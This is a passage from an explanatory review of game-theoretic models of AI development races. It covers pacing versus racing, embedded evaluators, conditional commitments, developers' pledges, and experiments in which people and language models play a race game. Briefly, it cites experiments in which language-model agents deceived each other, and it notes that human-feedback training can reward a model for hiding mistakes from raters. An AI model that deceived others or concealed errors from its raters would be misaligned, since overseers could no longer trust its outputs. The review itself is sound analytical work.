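The condition determines only the average research share, so one of three developers could do all the research while the other two did none.

Sharing findings can slow progress in Gan's model, which leaves out the benefit of not repeating each other's work. Gan assumes that three developers who pool their findings advance no faster than one developer with the same research share. If pooling did make research more productive, developers in the model could keep the same pace by doing less research. An outsider that read the findings but published nothing would have no reason to do less.

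Real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave out some research and reach foreign rivals. A delay gives the publisher a head start of the same length, which gives developers some reason to race again. With Gan's numbers, a six-month head start over two equally advanced rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent. Keeping research private also gives each developer a reason to speed up. Gan's model covers only domestic developers, and limiting publication to them would require some way to keep the research from foreign rivals.

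Publication doesn't enforce itself either. Once everyone else is publishing, a developer can gain by keeping its next important finding secret.

The model also leaves out misuse by third parties. Gan treats the danger as misalignment in the developers' own systems, so a terrorist group that reads the findings adds no risk in the model. Biology shows why this omission matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that governments and experts paid more attention to preventing the spread of biological weapons when researchers put the genetic sequences of Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens online at a time when terrorist groups were multiplying.

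In Gan's baseline, ideal publication lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, so the total risk would still fall unless misuse added a separate chance of more than about 73 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, that limit is about 22 percent. These limits apply only when everyone publishes everything immediately. Late or partial publication does less to slow the race, but outsiders may still learn most of what they need to misuse the technology. A slower race also gives them more time to use what they learn.

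A developer can avoid much of this danger by reporting what its system can do without explaining how to build it, although proof that something is possible may still encourage rivals to try harder.

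## Whether developers can see each other's safety effort and commit to conditions

A developer that won't be careful alone may still promise to be careful as long as its rivals are. This conditional commitment works only if the developer can see whether its rivals are being careful and has time to respond before the race is over. To deter cheating, the response must also harm a rival more than cheating helped it.

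Teams in the 2013 model can't react to one another, so they can't respond to each other's safety effort or commit to conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit to its capability. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances on its own at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms' capabilities are at or below the level of safety. Once the more capable firm has passed that level, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

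A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

Pacing and racing are easiest to compare when the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant λ. Suppose both firms start at the threshold and each currently earns 1 a year.

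- If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) a year, so each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so each firm is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the hazard the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 10 percent, both firms do better by pacing once the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year.

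In an invented example, α is 20 percent, β is 10 percent and r is 15 percent. At a hazard of 8 percent a year, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing is worth 7.7. At a hazard of 3 percent, racing is worth 12.5 years, so both firms prefer to race.

### Racing, pacing, or either

A second limit, (1 − g)α, divides the cases in which pacing pays into two.

| Hazard | What is an equilibrium | In the example |
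|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 5% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 10% a year |

Below the lower limit, pacing fails because each firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, so neither will accept less.

The upper limit comes from the case of a leader on the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a moment, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so β doesn't affect the choice, and slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. When both firms slow down, each also escapes some of the damage from the other's progress, which makes the lower limit smaller by (1 − g)β. Between the two limits, a firm wants to hold back only if its rival does too, as in the Stag Hunt.

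One way to sustain pacing there is a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. Both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, permanent pacing is possible exactly when it gives both firms at least as high a payoff as racing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above the upper limit the threat would not be credible, but the firms no longer need it.

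Pacing can also work without permanent punishment. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits, and then both pace. The leader gives up its lead, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rival does once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival will keep racing gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races throughout. The leader therefore doesn't slow down, because doing so would reduce its payoff by 1.5 percent.

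The label "only pacing" is a little too strong. It means that pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't, but the firms don't hold back from every starting point. If they are already far past the threshold, a pause means years of waiting while the existing unsafe systems still pose a danger. In the example with a hazard of 8 percent, two level firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years and race if it would take longer. A late warning may therefore fail to stop firms that would have heeded it earlier.

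These firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses. On the other hand, the firms have unrealistically good information, since each always knows its rival's exact capability and the position of the safety threshold.

### Work that rivals cannot see

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing too. This hurts the firm that switched first but doesn't reduce its lead, because both firms now move at full speed.

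With the same invented values as before, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

The lag limits of several years depend on how fast everything else moves. If profits, discounting and the hazard all ran at ten times these rates, the limit of 2.1 years would shrink to 11 weeks. Delays of a few months matter most in a fast race, or when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

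A firm may therefore gain by letting others see its internal progress, because its rivals then have less reason to fear that it is secretly speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that works inside the company and tracks its unreleased models. An embedded evaluator makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the lag.

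The assumption that AI models are harmless until release is hard to accept, because a developer could lose control of a system it has never released. Including that danger would probably make secret racing less attractive, because the cheater would face it before earning anything.

### Stopping first or stopping together

In the models above, a firm watches its rival and punishes it for speeding up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies a firm that stops for good, hoping its rival will notice and stop too. In this model, the danger comes from further development, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

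If there is some point at which a firm would want to stop racing provided its rival stopped too, the race can't go on forever when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. But if each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, alongside others in which they stop.

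In the main example of *Racing to Ruin*, news is too slow only if its average delay exceeds (λ − α + β)/(rα). This threshold is 15 years when the hazard λ is 100 percent a year, α is 50 percent, β is 25 percent and r is 10 percent. Slow news alone is therefore a minor obstacle in this example, and doubt about the rival is a bigger one.

Suppose a firm fears that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. It can stop first and hope the rival follows, or the two can agree to stop on a given date. With an agreed date, each firm is tempted to carry on for a while to check that the other has stopped. If firms can see sooner whether the other has stopped, stopping first is safer because a willing rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting to check, which undermines the agreed date.

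With the same numbers and only about an 8 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop, an agreed stopping date can work if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If news takes less than about 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile. At delays between these two, neither approach works, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Eight percent is enough trust only because racing is nearly hopeless in this example, worth 1.2 years of current profit compared with 10 if both stop immediately. The exact figures mean little for real developers, but the temptation to let the other side stop first and then check is easy to recognise.

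### Promises that depend on other promises

An agreement that takes effect only once everyone has accepted it can remove the problem of who goes first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states would award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote. The compact binds its members only when enough states have joined to decide the election.

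Game theorists study conditional commitments as commitment games, in which players first choose binding promises and then act on them. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of committing to a conditional choice back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1956. The condition is essential in a Prisoner's Dilemma because a one-sided commitment can't bring about mutual cooperation, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out.

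The earlier example of developers A and B shows why. If A promises to be careful whatever happens, B does best by being fast, which gives B 63 and A only 1. Now suppose each gives a machine the binding instruction "be careful if the other instruction is identical to this one, and otherwise be fast". The instructions match, so both are careful and each gets 50. A developer that submitted anything else would face a fast rival and get at most 30, so neither wants to change its instruction.

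This works when both sides know everything that matters. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends it to players with secrets, such as their military strength. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices, then determines what the player will do and whether to reveal the player's secret to each of the others. Players can withhold their secrets but can't lie about them.

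The devices that produce cooperation reveal their players' secrets and carry out the agreed plan if everyone else has submitted the agreed device. If a player hasn't, the others' devices punish that player and reveal nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that submitting these devices is an equilibrium for any achievable plan under which each player, given what it knows about itself, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. Every equilibrium of the game also meets this condition. The devices withhold the secrets from a cheater because learning them might allow it to avoid the punishment.

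Their example of two countries on the brink of war shows why it helps to make disclosure conditional. Country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory but doesn't know how strong country 2 is. If it thinks country 2 is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 rejects it and fights. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. So it keeps them out, and the countries go to war although both would prefer a settlement. With conditional devices, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to the settlement and to not attacking the weak point.

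AI developers face a similar difficulty. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a developer is going slowly may also see how its best model works. A developer could allow inspections more safely if its rivals had already bound themselves to allow them too and not to exploit what they learned.

Computer programs could in principle serve as the devices by reading each other's code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because a harmless difference in the code would set off a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead build on programs that simulate how the other program would behave towards them. To avoid simulating each other in an endless loop, the programs sometimes cooperate without checking, which makes them slightly exploitable. If they do this 1 percent of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

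No present institution or AI system comes close to the transparency this requires, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. A player would have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and showing the code may reveal the player's secret before any condition is met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment that releases only what the agents have agreed to reveal. Independently built systems might still fail to understand each other's commitments. Readable code also doesn't ensure good behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs both cooperated and deceived.

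The theorem is most useful as an upper limit on how much rivals can cooperate. It shows that secrets and self-interest don't by themselves rule out cooperation. Companies run by people still need courts, inspectors or governments to do what the devices do in the model.

### One careful developer against a common rule

Without such a mechanism, a developer can still slow down alone. Gan calculates how much this would lower the 75 percent risk that three racing developers create with research shares of 50 percent. In this calculation, one developer holds its share at a lower level, and the other two choose their best responses.

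| Research share of the careful developer | Rivals' research share | Risk with one careful developer | Risk if all follow the same limit | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the careful developer removes nearly all the hazard from its own work, which would lower the total risk to about 61 percent if its rivals didn't react. The rivals slow down somewhat in response, which lowers the risk further to 57 percent. But the careful developer finishes about four years after them, and under Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

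Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common pace wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. This follows partly from the assumption that each developer chooses a constant research share for the whole race, so none can watch for a broken pledge and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same kind of pledge can hold without outside enforcement if the danger is large enough and cheating is detected soon enough. Gan acknowledges that letting strategies change during the race could alter the results. The comparison in the table is a good guide to unconditional restraint, but not to a pledge that others can monitor and respond to.

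### What developers have promised

Real promises are looser than those in the models. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that was close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. Keeping this promise would remove a competitor when the race was closest. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and the charter set no penalty for deciding that none did.

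OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a condition that works the other way. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The clause resembles the threat in a grim trigger, but a rival has little reason to fear it, so it does more to protect OpenAI from falling behind than to deter carelessness.

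Anthropic has also made its commitment to pause more conditional. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the news site Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The commitment is therefore weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut safety is greatest.

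Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both described the preferences of a player in a Stag Hunt, who would rather cooperate if the others do too.

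After Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators and that Altman had pledged to match this. These pledges are a step towards letting rivals see each other's conduct, but they don't yet commit either company to any particular pace of development, and neither has said publicly what it would do if the other sped up.

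On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of oversight that each company is to set up: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies say they are "committed to doing this", and the text also includes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

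Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. It could still lower the risk if audits led companies to put more effort into safety. But the 25 percent safety share discussed earlier would leave racing developers with a risk of about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule on speed. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would race faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding without changing this.

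Gan's model leaves out what auditors might learn, so it may undervalue the Accord. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that outside evaluators could make a later agreement on speed easier to keep. The other companies would have to see the evaluators' findings, though, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results.

### What an outsider can check

The evidence an outsider needs depends on what the developers promised. If they promised a certain safety effort, the outsider needs evidence about their computing power and staff. A promise about speed is in one way easier to check, because tests of a developer's newest models measure progress directly.

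Data centres are hard to hide and use a great deal of electricity, so an outsider can estimate roughly how much computing power a company has. It is much harder to see how the company divides that power between customers, capability research and safety, because the same chips do all three jobs. Small shifts can matter. A developer that secretly raised its research share from 0.06 percent, the level under Gan's common rule, to 1 percent would have about 17 times as much computing power for research, which in Gan's model makes progress about four times as fast. An inspector would need access to the company's records of what it runs and some way to tell whether they were complete.

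Safety staff are easier to count, but outsiders learn less from the count. A researcher on a safety team may do work that also improves the product, and a company can rename a team without changing what it does. Headcount will also become less informative as AI systems take over more of the research.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see how far a rival's internal models have advanced, and evaluations come closest to showing this. They don't require the evaluator to classify every experiment as safety or capability work. However, an evaluator can test only the models it knows about, and results from a released model may be months out of date. Evaluators who work inside a company would help because they can follow a model while it is still in training. They could report that a model had passed an agreed limit without revealing how the company built it, much as the devices in DiGiovanni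 and Clifton's model disclose only what the players have agreed to share.

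## Repeated race games and what people and AI models do in them

Most of the models so far assume that developers choose by reasoning about what their rivals will do. A developer might instead copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* models a race between developers who copy each other in this way, using evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when players imitate more successful players. Researchers have since had people and AI models play a version of its game.

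### The rules

Two developers race to complete W steps, and in every round each plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs c and advances a developer one step, while playing unsafe costs nothing and advances it s steps, where s is more than 1. In each round they divide a small benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

Unsafe play can lead to a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The chance of a setback is p for a developer that is unsafe in every round and p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time. In the basic version, a setback doesn't hurt the rival.

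The developers belong to a larger population, usually of 100, and each follows one of three strategies. Some are always safe and some are always unsafe. The others are conditionally safe, which means that they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a developer that earns f₁ compares itself with one that earns f₂ and copies its strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

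where β measures how strongly developers respond to differences in earnings. If β is 0.1, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random. The model then gives the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

### Three regions of risk

Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race is 100 steps long. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 a round on average. The figures below leave out the small benefits and costs along the way, which hardly matter in such a short race.

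If s is 1.5, unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time safe developers take. Two unsafe developers would each earn 75 a round without the risk of a setback, and 75(1 − p) with that risk. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize and earns 150(1 − p) a round, while the safe one earns nothing.

| Risk of a setback (p) | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer facing a safe one |
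|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

Developers are better off if all of them are safe when 50 is more than 75(1 − p). In general, this requires

p > 1 − 1/s,

which is about 33 percent here.

Whether safe play spreads is a separate matter, because it depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of rival. When half the population is safe and half unsafe, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one averages 112.5(1 − p). Safe play has the advantage when

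p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or about 78 percent. Above this limit, a single safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe developer is to convert a safe one.

The two limits create three regions:

- Below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads, and developers earn more than they would if everyone were safe.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play still spreads, although all of them would earn more by being safe. *To regulate or not* calls this the dilemma zone.
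- Above 78 percent, safe play spreads and is also better for everyone.

Imitation can lead to unsafe play even where mutual safety is an equilibrium. Once the risk is above about 67 percent, a lone unsafe developer earns less than 50, so nobody gains by being the first to abandon safety, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. But up to a risk of 78 percent, a population of imitators still plays unsafe most of the time, because safe developers do so badly against unsafe ones.

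Conditionally safe developers don't change these limits in a short race, because an unsafe rival gets half a step ahead in the first round and a developer that copies it only afterwards never catches up.

Adding rivals widens the dilemma zone. With five developers per race, safe play spreads only when the risk is above 94 percent, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. The zone's lower limit stays at 33 percent.

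### Why regulating everywhere can do harm

A rule that forces everyone to be safe has a different effect in each region. At a risk of 60 percent, it raises each developer's earnings from 30 to 50. At 90 percent it changes little, because developers are already safe. At 20 percent it lowers their earnings from 60 to 50. A regulator would therefore have to know the risk and how much speed developers gain by being unsafe. If being unsafe doubled their speed, the middle region would run from 50 to 83 percent.

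However, the argument against regulating at low risk is based only on the developers' earnings. If every setback harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, safe play would be better for society when the risk is above about 17 percent. If it harmed the public nine times as much, that threshold would be about 3 percent. The argument therefore fits a product failure that mostly hurts the company responsible, but it is weak for a loss of control that harms everyone.

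*To regulate or not* also considers setbacks that hurt the safe rival. In a short race the limits stay the same, but this is because the safe rival has already lost the race and a setback can do it almost no further harm.

In a very long race, the benefits earned each round matter more than the final prize, and developers may be more careful than is best for their earnings. Suppose b is 4, c is 1 and nobody detects unsafe play. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so both do better by being unsafe when the risk p is below 50 percent. But conditionally safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25 percent, because they lose only a little in the first round before matching their rival, and they do well against each other. Between 25 and 50 percent, a regulator that cared only about developers' earnings would encourage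 them to take more risks.

### Networks, penalties and rewards

In the basic game, every developer is equally likely to meet and copy any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, instead placed developers in networks. They found that the conflict between private and collective interests shrinks when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. Influencing those few may then be enough to change how the others behave.

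Developers can also try to influence one another directly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which a safe developer can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. This slows the safe developer too.

Such a penalty can work even when it is very wasteful. If it slows both developers by at least 1.5 steps a round, neither makes any progress, so the unsafe developer never collects the prize. Safe play then spreads at any risk above 33 percent, and the dilemma zone disappears.

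A strong penalty that barely slows the developer imposing it can be harmful when the risk is low. Suppose a safe developer gives up 0.1 steps a round to slow an unsafe rival by 0.8. The safe developer then wins the race, moving at 0.9 steps a round against the rival's 0.7. Safe play can therefore take over at a risk of 20 percent, although developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe.

With rewards, a safe developer slows itself down to speed up another safe developer, perhaps by lending staff or sharing knowledge. If the help speeds up the other developer by 0.5 more than it slows the helper, helpers have the advantage over unsafe developers when the risk is above 67 percent, instead of 78 percent. But a safe developer that accepts help without giving any does even better, so helpers remain rare.

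Han and colleagues find that penalties usually reduce unsafe play more than rewards do in the dilemma zone. They recommend penalties when the risk is clearly high, but rewards when its size is unknown, because rewards don't suppress risk-taking where it benefits developers.

### What people did

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round they chose between a safe option that moved them one step forward and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more points. They could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk.

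Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its points from the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

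The table compares people's choices with the predictions of an imitation model in which players respond strongly to payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives the predicted rates.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe play predicted | Unsafe play from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

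The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. Its members were unsafe about 8 percentage points more often, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also took part at different times and had different backgrounds, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

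The imitation model fits the results only if it assumes a lot of noise. In the best-fitting version, β is 0.01, so a player has just a 52 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 points more. With that much noise, the model predicts a wide spread of strategies at any level of risk, so the fit is weak evidence that people learn by imitation.

Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could be unsafe without risking one. The 56 percent at the highest risk therefore does not simply reflect recklessness. A player who is safe in the first round against an always-unsafe rival, and then copies that rival, stays half a step behind over nine rounds and keeps 16.6 points with no risk. Two players who are both unsafe throughout expect only 6.8 points each when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

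A little unsafe play could also earn a player many more points. Against a rival that is always safe, a player who is unsafe once in nine rounds wins the race with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even in the highest-risk group. This earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Always being safe is therefore never an equilibrium in this game once players can change their choices during the race.

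### Rivals' moves and falling behind

People were much more likely to choose an unsafe move after their rival had done so. In a model that also accounts for their position and own earlier choices, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of unsafe play by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. People whose first move was unsafe also tended to play unsafe more often later, although this link was weaker.

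The evidence for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind makes people unsafe, is weaker. If both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised their odds of unsafe play by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Averaged over all situations, a player's position in the race had no clear effect.

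Unsafe players also tend to get ahead because they move faster, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. And a player who is behind has a reason other than fear to be unsafe, because losers keep the extra points. The study therefore gives only limited support to the theory that players who are behind take more risks.

The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned comparisons found nothing, and caution that the associations don't establish cause and effect. Still, the response to the rival's last move is large and appears in every version of the main analysis. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played. If the same is true of companies, choosing cautious managers may improve safety less than keeping rivals from seeing each other cut corners.

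The experiment is better evidence about how people react to a competitor than about how much risk AI companies would accept. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and the bonus for the whole session was at most £5. The players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other and knew the exact danger, whereas a developer has to guess the danger and answer to investors, engineers and regulators. The game also left out harm to anyone except the unsafe winner, so it doesn't test whether people would hold back to avoid a catastrophe that also hurt their rivals or the public.

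### What AI models did

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. Each model played both companies in 30 races, ten at each level of risk, and made each choice before seeing the other side's. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People were unsafe 56 percent of the time in the same rounds.

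The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices over whole races for the five models with published figures at each risk level.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
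| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, though much more gradually than the imitation model predicts. Claude Opus 5 changed abruptly, choosing the unsafe move almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The two GPT models showed no steady response.

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its moves depended little on what its rival did. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict each player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the program's predictive weight for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent.

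People also varied more from one another. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Replacing human participants with copies of one model would therefore misrepresent the range of human behaviour, even if the averages matched.

Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The comparison is a poor test of the theory about larger groups, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

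It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues report testing this only on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Some of the seven models' unsafe choices may therefore reflect poor arithmetic.

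Wording also had a large effect on the models. In some races, the researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent from the most cautious gamblers to the boldest. The two results measure different things, because the models were following an instruction while the people had revealed a preference. But a company that asked one of these models how much risk to take could get a very different answer just by describing itself differently.

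## When alignment work makes the product more valuable

Most race models treat safety effort as a pure cost. Miles Brundage questioned the 2013 model because customers might prefer careful companies. If they do, even a developer that ignores the danger of a catastrophe will invest in some safety to protect its sales.

### How much safety pays for itself

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on safety loses 900/x million in sales because its AI makes mistakes, ignores instructions or produces harmful text. The same work makes a catastrophe less likely, and the expected loss from one, added up over everybody, is 1,600/x million.

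| Safety spending | Lost sales | Spending plus lost sales | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| 20 | 45 | 65 | 80 | 145 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 53 | 113 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 40 | 102.5 |
| 50 | 18 | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| 60 | 15 | 75 | 27 | 102 |

Raising alignment spending from 10 million to 20 million wins back 45 million in sales, but raising it from 30 million to 40 million wins back only 7.5 million, less than the 10 million it costs. Profit is highest at 30 million, where one more million of spending brings in one more million of sales. If the developer also counted the expected loss from catastrophe, it would spend 50 million. Competition therefore threatens only the 20 million between these two levels. That 20 million still matters, because spending it would lower the developer's profit by 8 million but reduce the expected loss from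 catastrophe by 21 million.

However, a race can also reduce spending on safety that customers would pay for, because the developer could spend the same money on speed. If each million spent on safety lowers its expected winnings from the race by 3 million, the developer stops where another million brings in 4 million of sales, just enough to cover the million spent and the 3 million lost. It then spends 15 million on safety, half of what it would choose without the race.

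### Training with human feedback

Training with human feedback is the best-known alignment work that also helped sell a product. People compare several answers from an AI model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method for goals that people recognise when they see them but can't write down exactly.

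It was also good for business. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, which it released that November. ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field, so the work that made models better behaved probably also sped up the race. It is hard to know by how much, since companies already wanted useful chatbots and might have found another way to make them.

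The method rewards what people can see in an answer. If a model hides a mistake well enough, raters will give the answer a good score.

### Who pays when the provider and the seller are different companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use it for chatbots that sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the reputational damage and any penalties, none of which fall directly on the provider.

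1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further training to do with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

Accidents add b/Nᵝ to a firm's cost for each unit it sells. Here N is the effective amount of safety training, b is the cost that training can remove, and β measures how quickly training removes it. A firm wants

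N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

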